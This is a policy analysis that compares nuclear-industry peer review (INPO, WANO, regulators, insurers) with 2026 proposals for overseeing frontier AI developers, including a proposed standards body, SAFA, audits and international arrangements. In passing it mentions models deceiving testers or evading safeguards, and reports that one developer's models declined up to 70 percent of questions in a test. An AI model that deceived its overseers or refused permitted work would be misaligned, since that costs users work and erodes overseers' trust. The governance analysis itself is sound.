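Responsible Care added certification by outsiders in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that this made no statistical difference to how fast members' emissions fell compared with non-members'. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside checks and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. This figure can't show whether the programme caused the fall, because non-members' emissions were also falling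 in earlier years.

Certification may have failed to help because the codes dealt with management practices, and a company could follow them without polluting less. It may also have failed because a poor result had too few consequences for a company. WANO's compulsory grades could have the same weakness. But WANO has always sent outsiders to look at plants, which Responsible Care did not do at first, and its members have more to fear from one another. As King and Lenox pointed out, a chemical association can protect its industry's reputation by influencing public perceptions instead of reducing pollution. Publicity would do much less for the nuclear industry after a meltdown.

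King and Lenox thought INPO had done better because it was backed by the NRC, which Rees had called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also noted that INPO had fewer members, and that regulation had reduced competition between them. They had not studied INPO themselves. They thought independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups might also supply the outside pressure that was missing. Their results count against relying on peer pressure alone, but do not show that outside pressure has to come from a regulator.

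Offshore oil drilling provides more direct evidence about regulators. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the death rate per hour worked between 2004 and 2009 was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. Britain had required companies to show how they managed safety as a whole since the early 1990s, while the American industry's lobby group had fought a similar rule for years. Since many of the companies were the same, their character can't explain all of the difference. Regulation is a plausible cause, though working conditions may also have differed. The comparison doesn't show whether a regulator makes companies listen to their peers.

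### The nuclear cases side by side

The nuclear cases are few, and several of the possible causes tend to occur together.

| Case | Could and would the regulator stop the plant? | Did an insurer see the reviews? | Small national industry? | Owner | What came of peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, 1984 to March 1987 | It could, but had not yet | Yes | Yes | Private | New programmes, little real change |
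| Peach Bottom, after the NRC's order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Private | Top executives left |
| Chernobyl Unit 3, late 1990s | Unclear | Not known | No | State | WANO's board alerted other governments |
| TEPCO before 2011 | For fraud, but not for outdated design | Not known | Yes | Private | TEPCO says it acted on each finding, but none is known to have covered tsunamis |
| Ohi, 2015 | Yes | Not known | Yes | Private | Managers accepted WANO's criticism |
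| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2020 to 2023 | Yes | Not known | Yes | State-controlled | No known warning, and the regulator acted |
| Hamaoka, to 2026 | Yes | Not known | Yes | Private | No known warning, and an insider told the regulator |
| Zaporizhzhia since 2022 | Two regulators claim authority | Not known | No | State | WANO could not send reviewers |

Peach Bottom is the cleanest comparison, because the company had the same insurer, owners and peers before and after the NRC's order. Even there, INPO had also begun taking its concerns to the company's directors, so the order was not the only change.

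The cases cannot separate the insurer's effect from the regulator's. The only plant whose insurer is known to have seen the reviews was American and also answered to the NRC. None of the cases outside the United States is known to have had both a strong regulator and a reviewer that reported to it. The Japanese cases show that private owners and a small national industry are not enough to give a reviewer leverage, though either might help when combined with something else.

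We can't use WANO's own history to separate the effects of more staff, more frequent visits and compulsory grades, because WANO hired the staff in order to visit more often and introduced the grades in the same few years.

The public record also overrepresents failures. Scandals lead to investigations that produce documents, while a company that reluctantly gives in to its reviewers has no reason to announce it. Both INPO and WANO may therefore have more leverage than these cases suggest, and the gap between them could be larger or smaller than it looks.

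## A proposed American standards body for frontier AI

An American nuclear operator can lose its licence, and its insurer reads its peer reviews. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, has no equivalent licence or insurer in the United States. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would test these companies' models before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, but a model would later have to pass before its developer could release it in the American market.

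### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA licenses people who work in securities, watches the markets for manipulation and is funded by its members' fees. American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that it expels loses its business.

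Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the new body's board. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power. The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". It would encourage developers of these models to publish technical details, guard against intruders, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

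In the voluntary phase, developers would share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would write them in consultation with the developers, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

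The mandatory phase would begin once the tests had been "shown to be effective and robust". Hassabis thought it could follow quickly, but he did not say who would decide whether the tests met this standard or which law would make them compulsory. He also said the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough.

### From a federal plan to a company plan

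Hassabis's competitors supported the idea, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI had a practical reason to want the standards body. In June, American export controls had forced Anthropic to take two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for a time, and OpenAI had made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request. 杨 reports in *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查* that both companies thought the government had overreacted. A regular test with known rules would have been easier to plan around.

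The administration was considering a similar body, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up the plan, under which the body would answer to the SEC. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further, as 李 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

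In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would support outside testing, set rules for reporting accidents and security breaches, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, because a centre in the Commerce Department already does some of this work. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined.

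The same three companies and Microsoft had already founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It works on safety and common standards but has no known power to inspect or punish its members. 李 described SAFA as an attempt at a stronger body. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, and told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another institution.

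President Trump, who dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September, chose a voluntary accord. He signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says "over time, it may make sense" to turn the promises into law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

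On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the control standards and board reviews are due in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. On this timetable, each company will choose its auditor before the standards are due, and probably before SAFA can accredit anyone.

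### How the plans compare with INPO

| | INPO | Hassabis's voluntary phase | Hassabis's mandatory phase | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | INPO's staff and people on loan from other utilities | The body's staff, with federal agencies and the National Labs | The same, with secret tests | An auditor that the company hires |
| Who sees the results? | The company, its insurer and, in serious cases, the NRC | Not specified | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |
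| What does a failing company lose? | Its standing with other executives, cheaper insurance and, if the NRC steps in, the right to run the plant | Nothing definite | The right to release the model in the United States | Nothing definite |
| Which agency stands behind it? | The NRC | A federal overseer, not named | A federal overseer, not named | None, though a White House task force agrees the deadlines |

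On paper, the mandatory phase would be stronger than INPO. INPO has to start with inspections and grades before escalating to the NRC, whereas a developer that failed the test would immediately be barred from launching in the United States. Neither of the plans that companies were pursuing in December has a penalty like this.

INPO inspects how a company works, while Hassabis's body would mainly test the finished model and only encourage good practice inside the company. A test of the reactors at Peach Bottom would not have found the sleeping operators. A developer can also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent accidents in that period. In a letter to the Senate published by the campaign group ARI (2026), a coalition asked for examinations before internal use as well.

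Insiders exposed the worst misconduct at Peach Bottom, TEPCO and Chubu. Hassabis's essay includes no way for a developer's employees to bring a concern to the new body, though one would be easy to add.

Under the accord, an AI auditor's reports would go to directors from the start, whereas INPO turned to Peach Bottom's directors only after years of criticising the executives. This could matter at a company whose board can dismiss the chief executive, but it would matter less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

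### Would the voluntary phase resemble WANO?

In its early years, WANO waited for plants to invite it, and a plant could ignore the report without consequence. The voluntary phase would work in much the same way. A developer could submit the models it was proud of and hold back one it was worried about. Because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, a developer could also hand over a model the day before launch. Outside testers already depend on this kind of goodwill. Developers give them access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

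Hassabis expected the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, as INPO's top grade does. But INPO gives its top grade for running a plant well, whereas a developer would earn the title by building a powerful model and would keep it even if the model failed its safety test.

The voluntary phase is supposed to end, and this is the important difference from WANO, whose founders never held out the prospect of compulsory reviews. A developer that expects compulsory tests in a year has good reason to learn how they work and help shape them, and a record of ignoring them during the voluntary phase could count against it later.

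All of this depends on whether developers believe the second phase will come. No federal agency has general authority to license AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors, and Hassabis tied the change to evidence that the tests work, not to a date. The developers would help write the early tests, and those that disliked compulsion could always argue that the tests weren't ready. The threat of a second phase would be much more credible if Congress passed a law now that named the agency, fixed the date and let the agency demand access to a model in the meantime.

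In June 2026 the government showed that it could keep a finished model off the market, but a few months later it dropped its draft order after two prominent executives objected. A developer deciding how seriously to take a voluntary test would probably give more weight to the second event, because it concerned the body that was to do the testing. SAFA has no second phase, so it would be the closest of the proposed plans to WANO.

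### The danger of capture

An examiner funded by the industry may go easy on it. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom had been senior AI officials in the US government, compared the arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent such leniency by giving public members a majority on its board, but critics worry that those members' own interests shift over time. The three writers wanted money from outside the industry to pay for defining what "safe" means, with developers funding only shared testing tools.

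Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, feared that large companies would use the rules against small ones. In September he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has an interest because he runs a competitor, but his worry is reasonable if three companies decide which models count as frontier and who may audit them.

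INPO's treatment of Peach Bottom suggests that a reviewer funded by industry can still be tough on it, but INPO had the NRC's backing. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would help write the early tests, which is closer to how NISA let operators justify a gap in its safety rules.

### Few companies, fierce competition

The leaders of only six companies signed the September accord, and a group that small could easily hold a meeting like the one where INPO's president reads out the grades. But a body with few members depends heavily on each of them. If SAFA's three founders shared its costs equally, one founder's departure after a bad review would cut its budget by a third.

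American utilities can lend INPO their engineers because they mostly do not compete for the same customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic would learn things of great commercial value to OpenAI. Nuclear-style peer review is therefore difficult in AI, and a reviewing body would have to hire its own experts away from the companies it tests. It would also hold unreleased models from every major developer, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, as Nguyen and colleagues pointed out. The body would thus have a better reason for secrecy than WANO has, though secrecy would have the same drawback.

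Competition also weakens the sense of shared danger. A serious AI accident might bring strict new rules for everyone, as a nuclear accident would, but a smaller failure could send customers to a competitor. A month's delay also hurts an AI developer far more when its competitors release new models every few months.

Antitrust law limits what competing companies may agree to do. A joint promise to delay releases or slow development could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output, even if every company's motive were safety. The SEC's supervision gives FINRA some legal protection from such claims, and a federal overseer might do the same for Hassabis's body. SAFA would lack that protection unless Congress or an agency provided it.

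Frontier developers have no mutual insurer like NEIL, and their products change too fast for INPO's methods. INPO can return to the same reactor for decades to see whether a fault is still there, but a developer may have replaced a model before anyone can do a follow-up review. Nguyen and colleagues warned that a certificate issued on one day means little for a system that keeps changing. This is another reason to review the company as well as the model, because a company's security, staff and habits change more slowly.

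### The case for a government examiner

Alternatively, the government could do the examining. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that teams of federal examiners work inside the leading developers while they build their models, much as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to sites and models and would check each model's safeguards against a scale of hazard levels, which government agencies would publish within six months. Their remit would cover national security but not business decisions.

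Such examiners could work without an invitation or industry funding. They could handle classified findings, and they would be on site before a launch date put everyone under pressure. The proposal is less specific about what they could do if a developer ignored them. Its clearest penalties are for companies that conceal or recklessly ignore risks in AI for military and intelligence use. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and wants a counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the start.

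Some members of Congress favour a federal role too. In September senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that included a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

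The nuclear record gives some reasons for caution about relying on a government agency. The industry captured NISA, and the NRC's inspectors did not discover how bad conditions were at Peach Bottom. A new AI agency would also have a weaker tradition of independence from the White House than the NRC has. It might struggle to hire experts too, because most people who can test a frontier model work for the companies that build them.

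The government can use both an industry body and an agency, as INPO and the NRC show. An industry body with well-paid staff could find the problems while a small federal agency held the power to stop a release, provided that the body had to report serious findings to the agency. Hassabis's text is compatible with this arrangement but doesn't require the body to report those findings.

### Foreign developers and open models

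Hassabis wrote that his framework could apply to frontier models from any country. In the mandatory phase, it would apply to every developer that wanted American customers, so Cohere would have to pass if one of its models crossed the threshold. The American market is large enough to make that a serious demand. But the requirement would cover only releases in the United States. An American company whose model failed could still launch it in Europe or Asia unless another law, such as the export controls used in June, prevented it.

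Openly released models are harder to control because their developers publish the model files, which anyone can then copy, alter and run. Hassabis wanted the framework to cover these models too, and a willing developer could submit one for testing before publication. The government might also forbid American cloud companies from offering a model that had failed. But nobody could recall the copies, and a repair made after release would not reach people who kept using the old files. SAFA's planners did not expect to include Meta or most open-model developers in the first round of assessments, though a developer might come under SAFA's standards later if its models became capable enough.

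Fortune reported that the Chinese company Moonshot released a powerful model, Kimi K3, within days of Hassabis's proposal, and that President Xi signalled continued support for open-source AI at about the same time. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give an unreleased model to a body that works with the US National Labs, so the voluntary phase would probably miss Chinese models. As Nguyen and colleagues expected, even friendly governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept a body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. The mandatory phase could bar a Chinese model from the American market, but a developer that earned its money in China and gave its models away everywhere else would lose very little.

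## Peer review of AI developers across borders

A review of every frontier developer, not only those that need American customers, would face WANO's problem, because no authority has power over all the companies it would inspect. Other governments, customers and suppliers might each provide part of the missing pressure.

### What writers on AI take from the nuclear industry

Proposals for governing AI, especially those about catastrophic risks, often draw on nuclear precedents. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied how nuclear and aviation companies organised their own safety work. They drew four lessons from each industry and concluded that voluntary programmes can play an important role in AI because developers have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. They addressed five recommendations to industry consortia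 and two to national regulators, so they evidently did not expect the consortia to be sufficient on their own.

Their sources include incident statistics, case histories, expert assessments and industry reports. This evidence can show that American reactors became safer after 1979, but it can't easily show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. WANO's findings are confidential, so even less evidence is available outside the United States.

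The paper also focuses mainly on American institutions. Its advice is for two AI consortia, the Frontier Model Forum and one that the US government's AI Safety Institute convened. Its lessons therefore apply better to INPO, which operates under a single government, than to WANO.

RAND, an American research institute, studied seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It questioned whether voluntary commitments would be enough while AI developers compete, and warned that strict government rules could shut out small companies.

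### Testing one another's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to peer review by running their own safety tests on each other's models. Each relaxed some safeguards to allow the other's tests, and both published their results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help simulated users who wanted to do harm.

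The testers used the interfaces that the companies sell to programmers, so neither company had to let a competitor's engineers into its offices. This protected trade secrets but left out most of what a nuclear review examines, such as how staff behave and whether managers listen to them. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a release. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, the two companies also came close to agreeing on stress tests of each other's AI before a string of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology. OpenAI later began to rethink its safety strategies in response to fears among its employees and others, and one option was to revive the stress-test plan.

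Governments have tested models together too. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. In November of that year, nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of such institutes, without China. The network's members have mostly used joint exercises to compare testing methods, for example in different languages, and have not used them to decide whether a particular model should go on sale.

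Developers also invite private evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding this work, but that people doubted both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. One reason to doubt their independence, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is that developers usually grant access to private information through individual contracts and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

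The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 and later added a system in which companies report on their own safety work, with no visits from inspectors. At an event recorded by the University of Tokyo (2026), a Japanese official said that these reports let users, markets and policymakers see safety information.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse? | Who sees the findings? | What follows a bad one? |
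|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests | Either company | The public, after both companies publish | Embarrassment |
| Joint tests by government institutes | The developer | The developer and the governments, with a public summary | Advice to the developer |
| Private evaluators | The developer | The developer, and others if the contract allows | Whatever the contract provides |
| G7 reporting | The developer | The public | Possible questions from customers and officials |

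The AI arrangements are more open than WANO's, which gives outsiders a chance to react. But a developer that expects a bad result can refuse to take part, just as easily as nuclear operators could refuse WANO's early reviews.

### Proposals for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The auditors would interview staff and read records of how the company makes safety decisions. They would look for four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Such an audit would be closer in scope to an INPO review than to most current AI tests.

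The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second level requires more private information and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Nobody can yet audit at the top two levels. TEPCO's staff doctored an inspection report to mislead the ministry, and an audit at the lower levels might miss a similar deception at an AI company.

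Directors, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and the public would see a summary. A conclusion would lapse automatically once an important assumption behind it stopped being true, for instance if the developer changed the model. This is a sensible way to certify a model that changes every few weeks.

A developer could still refuse an audit unless a law or a customer demanded one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, and they want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. That threat would make auditors more careful, but it would not force a developer to fix anything. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, and those organisations would gain business if such audits were widely adopted.

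AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that private verifiers tend to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and propose standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. None of these safeguards exists for the auditors that American developers have promised to hire by the end of December. As Stan pointed out, those auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

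### Regulators that share a review

Several national regulators could act on the same report, each within its own borders. If enough of them had the power and the will to do so, a world regulator would be unnecessary.

The European Union already has some of this power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, including foreign ones. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a danger, which gives outside findings a route to the regulator. WANO has no comparable route to most nuclear regulators.

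To rely on one another's reviews, regulators also need tests whose results mean the same thing everywhere. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for federal AI rules for detailing how those rules would override state laws but saying much less about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. The shared testing tools that Nguyen and colleagues proposed in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations would let regulators in Brussels and Seoul compare results even if they disagreed about what to do with them.

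A developer might refuse a review if it knew that ten governments would read everything. WANO's leaders defended confidentiality for a similar reason. The participating countries could agree that regulators would see only serious findings that the developer had failed to fix by a set deadline. Developers would then have a reason to fix problems early, and their staff could speak with less fear of publicity.

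*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for stronger arrangements and recommended a treaty. Developers that used more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would solve the enforcement problem in principle, but governments rejected much weaker international powers over nuclear plants after both Chernobyl and Fukushima.

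### Certifying countries

Another possibility is to certify countries instead of companies. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulation of AI met an agreed standard. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that failed, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. A government that wanted to protect a careless developer would put its other exporters at risk, who would then have a reason to complain.

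The Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989, uses a milder form of this pressure against money laundering. Its members review one another's laws and enforcement. It can't fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then look more carefully at business with those countries, partly because their own regulators expect them to. The lists depend on many national regulators for their force, and they could not work if the results were secret.

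AI would be harder to police this way. Banks record where money comes from, but a machine part carries no trace of the AI model an engineer used to design it. An import ban would probably have to start with AI services themselves, which are easier to identify. Bans would also be harder to impose on large countries. Most countries could stop buying from a small country that failed the standard, but few could do without American software and cloud services and everything made with them.

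The organisation would also be judging regulators, not developers. Before 2011, Japan had a nuclear regulator (NISA), inspections and a full set of legal penalties, so it might well have passed an examination of its laws. An examiner would have had to find out whether NISA was willing to use its powers. The IAEA's 2007 mission came close to addressing that question but worded its criticism gently.

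### Insurers, customers and lenders

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer risks its own money when it judges a developer safe, so it has less reason to be lenient than an auditor who only collects a fee. A large insurer also works in many countries and could use one review in all of them.

American nuclear law offers a more ambitious model. The blogger aashishreddy explains that the Price-Anderson Act requires operators to buy as much private insurance as they can get, and that every operator has to contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how well the others run their plants. Frontier AI developers in several countries could, in theory, sign a similar agreement.

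The history of the act is less encouraging than this account suggests. Congress passed it in 1957 and added the shared payments in 1975, but American utilities were still working in isolation from one another at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The payments were small at first, at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, so larger ones might have worked better. Even so, shared liability evidently did not produce peer review until an accident frightened the industry. The arrangement also depended on a government that could make every operator join.

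Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude these risks from ordinary policies. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to read a review of it. The worst AI accidents could also cost more than any insurer can pay, in which case premiums would not reflect them.

Large customers could act sooner, without waiting for a treaty. A hospital group or a defence ministry can require an up-to-date audit in its next contract, and a bank can require one when it lends for a data centre. But these buyers and lenders mostly care about their own losses. A hospital wants to know whether a model gives its doctors accurate answers, and it may care much less whether criminals abroad could use the same model in a cyberattack.

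### Chips and cloud services

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs many of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that TSMC needs. A handful of governments could therefore deny new chips to a developer that ignored a serious finding. This would work slowly, because the developer's existing chips would keep running.

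A cloud company can cut off a customer much faster. But Google owns its data centres, so no outside cloud company could cut it off, and a developer dropped by one provider might find another.

The larger drawback is that American companies and the American government hold much of this power. They could use it against a developer in Canada or France, but are much less likely to use it against an American developer that the White House wants to protect. The power would also be difficult to use against Chinese developers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Chinese officials would probably see a safety condition as one more trade restriction, and a threat to withhold chips would have less effect because China is already preparing to do without them.

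### A developer ignores a finding

A made-up case shows how these pressures might combine. A developer expects its new model to earn $500 million a month, $300 million at home and $200 million abroad. An international review team finds that thieves could copy the model's files, and the company needs three months to fix this. If it waits, it will lose $1.5 billion in sales to competitors, so it launches on time.

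If the home government is willing to act, the review body sends it the finding, and the regulator forbids the launch until the repair is finished. The company loses $500 million for every month it argues, so it has a strong reason to start the repair. Philadelphia Electric's directors were in a similar position once the NRC had shut Peach Bottom. The reviewers needed only the right to pass on their findings.

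The United States showed in 2026 that it could hold back a model, but its methods would not help a reviewer much. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. A company that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether fixing a reviewer's finding will get its model released, so it may do better to lobby the White House.

Now suppose the home government refuses to act because it sees the company as a national asset in a race. Countries that account for half of the company's foreign sales ban the model until the company fixes the fault. The bans cost the company $100 million a month. Its cheapest option is to launch at home, fix the fault over the next three months and then enter the closed markets. It loses $300 million instead of $1.5 billion.

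The foreign bans would therefore get the fault fixed, but only after the model had been on sale for three months. That delay could make the fix useless, because thieves who copied the files in the second month would keep their copy. For many other faults, a late fix is much better than none. The bans would also do nothing about risky work inside the company before the launch.

The result depends heavily on where the developer sells. If the company came from a small country and earned 90 percent of its income abroad, bans by every foreign government would cost it $450 million a month, leaving it almost nothing to gain by launching early. Closing foreign markets would therefore work well against a Canadian or French developer but badly against one from the United States or China, which have huge home markets and produce the most capable models.

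A government can also change its mind between one finding and the next. After ARI's complaint that the administration was blocking releases, the White House signed its accord with the developers. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Two months after ARI's complaint, Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complained that nobody in the federal government seemed willing to stop OpenAI's chief executive from deciding how much risk the public should accept. A developer had less to fear from a serious finding in October than in August.

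### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The US government had little to gain from letting Philadelphia Electric run a bad plant. But the United States and China each want their AI developers to stay ahead, so the government best placed to enforce a finding may also be the one that most wants to avoid a delay. Japan's industry ministry had a milder form of this conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and housed the regulator, NISA. NISA's record suggests that such conflicts can weaken enforcement.

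AI harm also crosses borders more easily than radiation does. Fallout from Chernobyl weakened with distance, but a model that helps someone break into computers is as dangerous on another continent as it is next door. This gives foreign governments a better claim to a say over AI developers than they had over reactors. It also means many possible victims have no vote in the developer's country and no influence over its regulator.

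A regulator can shut a reactor after a bad inspection, but nobody can recall a stolen or published model. An AI reviewer therefore has to get a serious fault fixed before a model leaves the developer's control. This requires more leverage than WANO has ever had, and much faster action.

### The United States and China

American and Soviet operators joined WANO while their governments still aimed nuclear missiles at each other. Both wanted to prevent another Chernobyl, and they did not compete for customers. Running a commercial reactor also involved few secrets that an enemy could use. Frontier AI models, by contrast, have military and intelligence uses, and their files are worth stealing.

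The United States and China each have reason to doubt a reviewer from the other. American security officials would be very unlikely to let a Chinese engineer inspect the computers that hold an unreleased model. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about the American plans. Stan reports that the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the developers' audit deadlines. According to 李, the people being discussed to lead SAFA, the planned industry body, included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

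China and the United States have also preferred different forums. China signed the joint statement of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused. That July, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Companies have found it easier to agree on mild terms. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the same voluntary safety commitments as the leading American developers.

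China has accepted American inspectors in one sensitive field, the auditing of Chinese companies listed in New York. For more than a decade it kept an American regulator from fully inspecting the accounting firms that audit these companies. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and in December the regulator announced that it had received complete access for the first time. The regulator later published serious faults in the firms' work.

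The threat to close a market therefore succeeded where years of negotiation had failed, and China let the inspectors in for companies that needed American investors. But that same month, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. Frontier developers are probably more like the companies that left, especially if they work with the armed forces or earn little in the United States.

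WANO's regional centres suggest a less demanding arrangement. Chinese reviewers could inspect Chinese developers and American reviewers American ones, using the same criteria, and the two sides could exchange their conclusions without showing each other any models. At first, neither side would have much reason to trust the other's favourable reports. Pate disliked WANO's regions staffing review teams entirely from their own members, and national rivalry would make the weakness of such teams worse. Reviewers from a third country, such as Singapore, might be able to join both teams if each side trusted them to keep secrets.

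### What a weak body could still do

An international review body could still be worth having despite these difficulties. WANO helped operators who were willing to learn and, without help from regulators, got the last plants that weren't reporting their mishaps to start doing so. Many AI developers would presumably like to know how a competitor discovered that its model was deceiving its testers, or how thieves got into another company's systems. Such knowledge can prevent accidents even if nobody can force developers to use it.

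Some of this exchange already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, which lists sharing information and identifying good practice among its main tasks and had completed a first round of grants for safety research by 2024. Its founders are all American companies, so an international body could add most by bringing in developers from other countries. That body could start with reports of accidents and near misses, as WANO did, because these reveal less about a model than an inspection would.

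Personal contact also has value. WANO's exchanges let Soviet and Western plant managers see one another's work, and in 2022 WANO could still discuss Zaporizhzhia with both its Ukrainian and Russian members. If a model caused serious damage in several countries, it would help for safety staff in California and Beijing to already know whom to call.

This reply is persuasive as long as nobody mistakes membership for safety. A careless AI developer might join a body that required little of it, as the dirtier chemical companies joined Responsible Care, and governments might put off legislation because the body existed. The founders could reduce this danger by naming the developers that had refused a review or left a serious finding unresolved, without publishing the findings.

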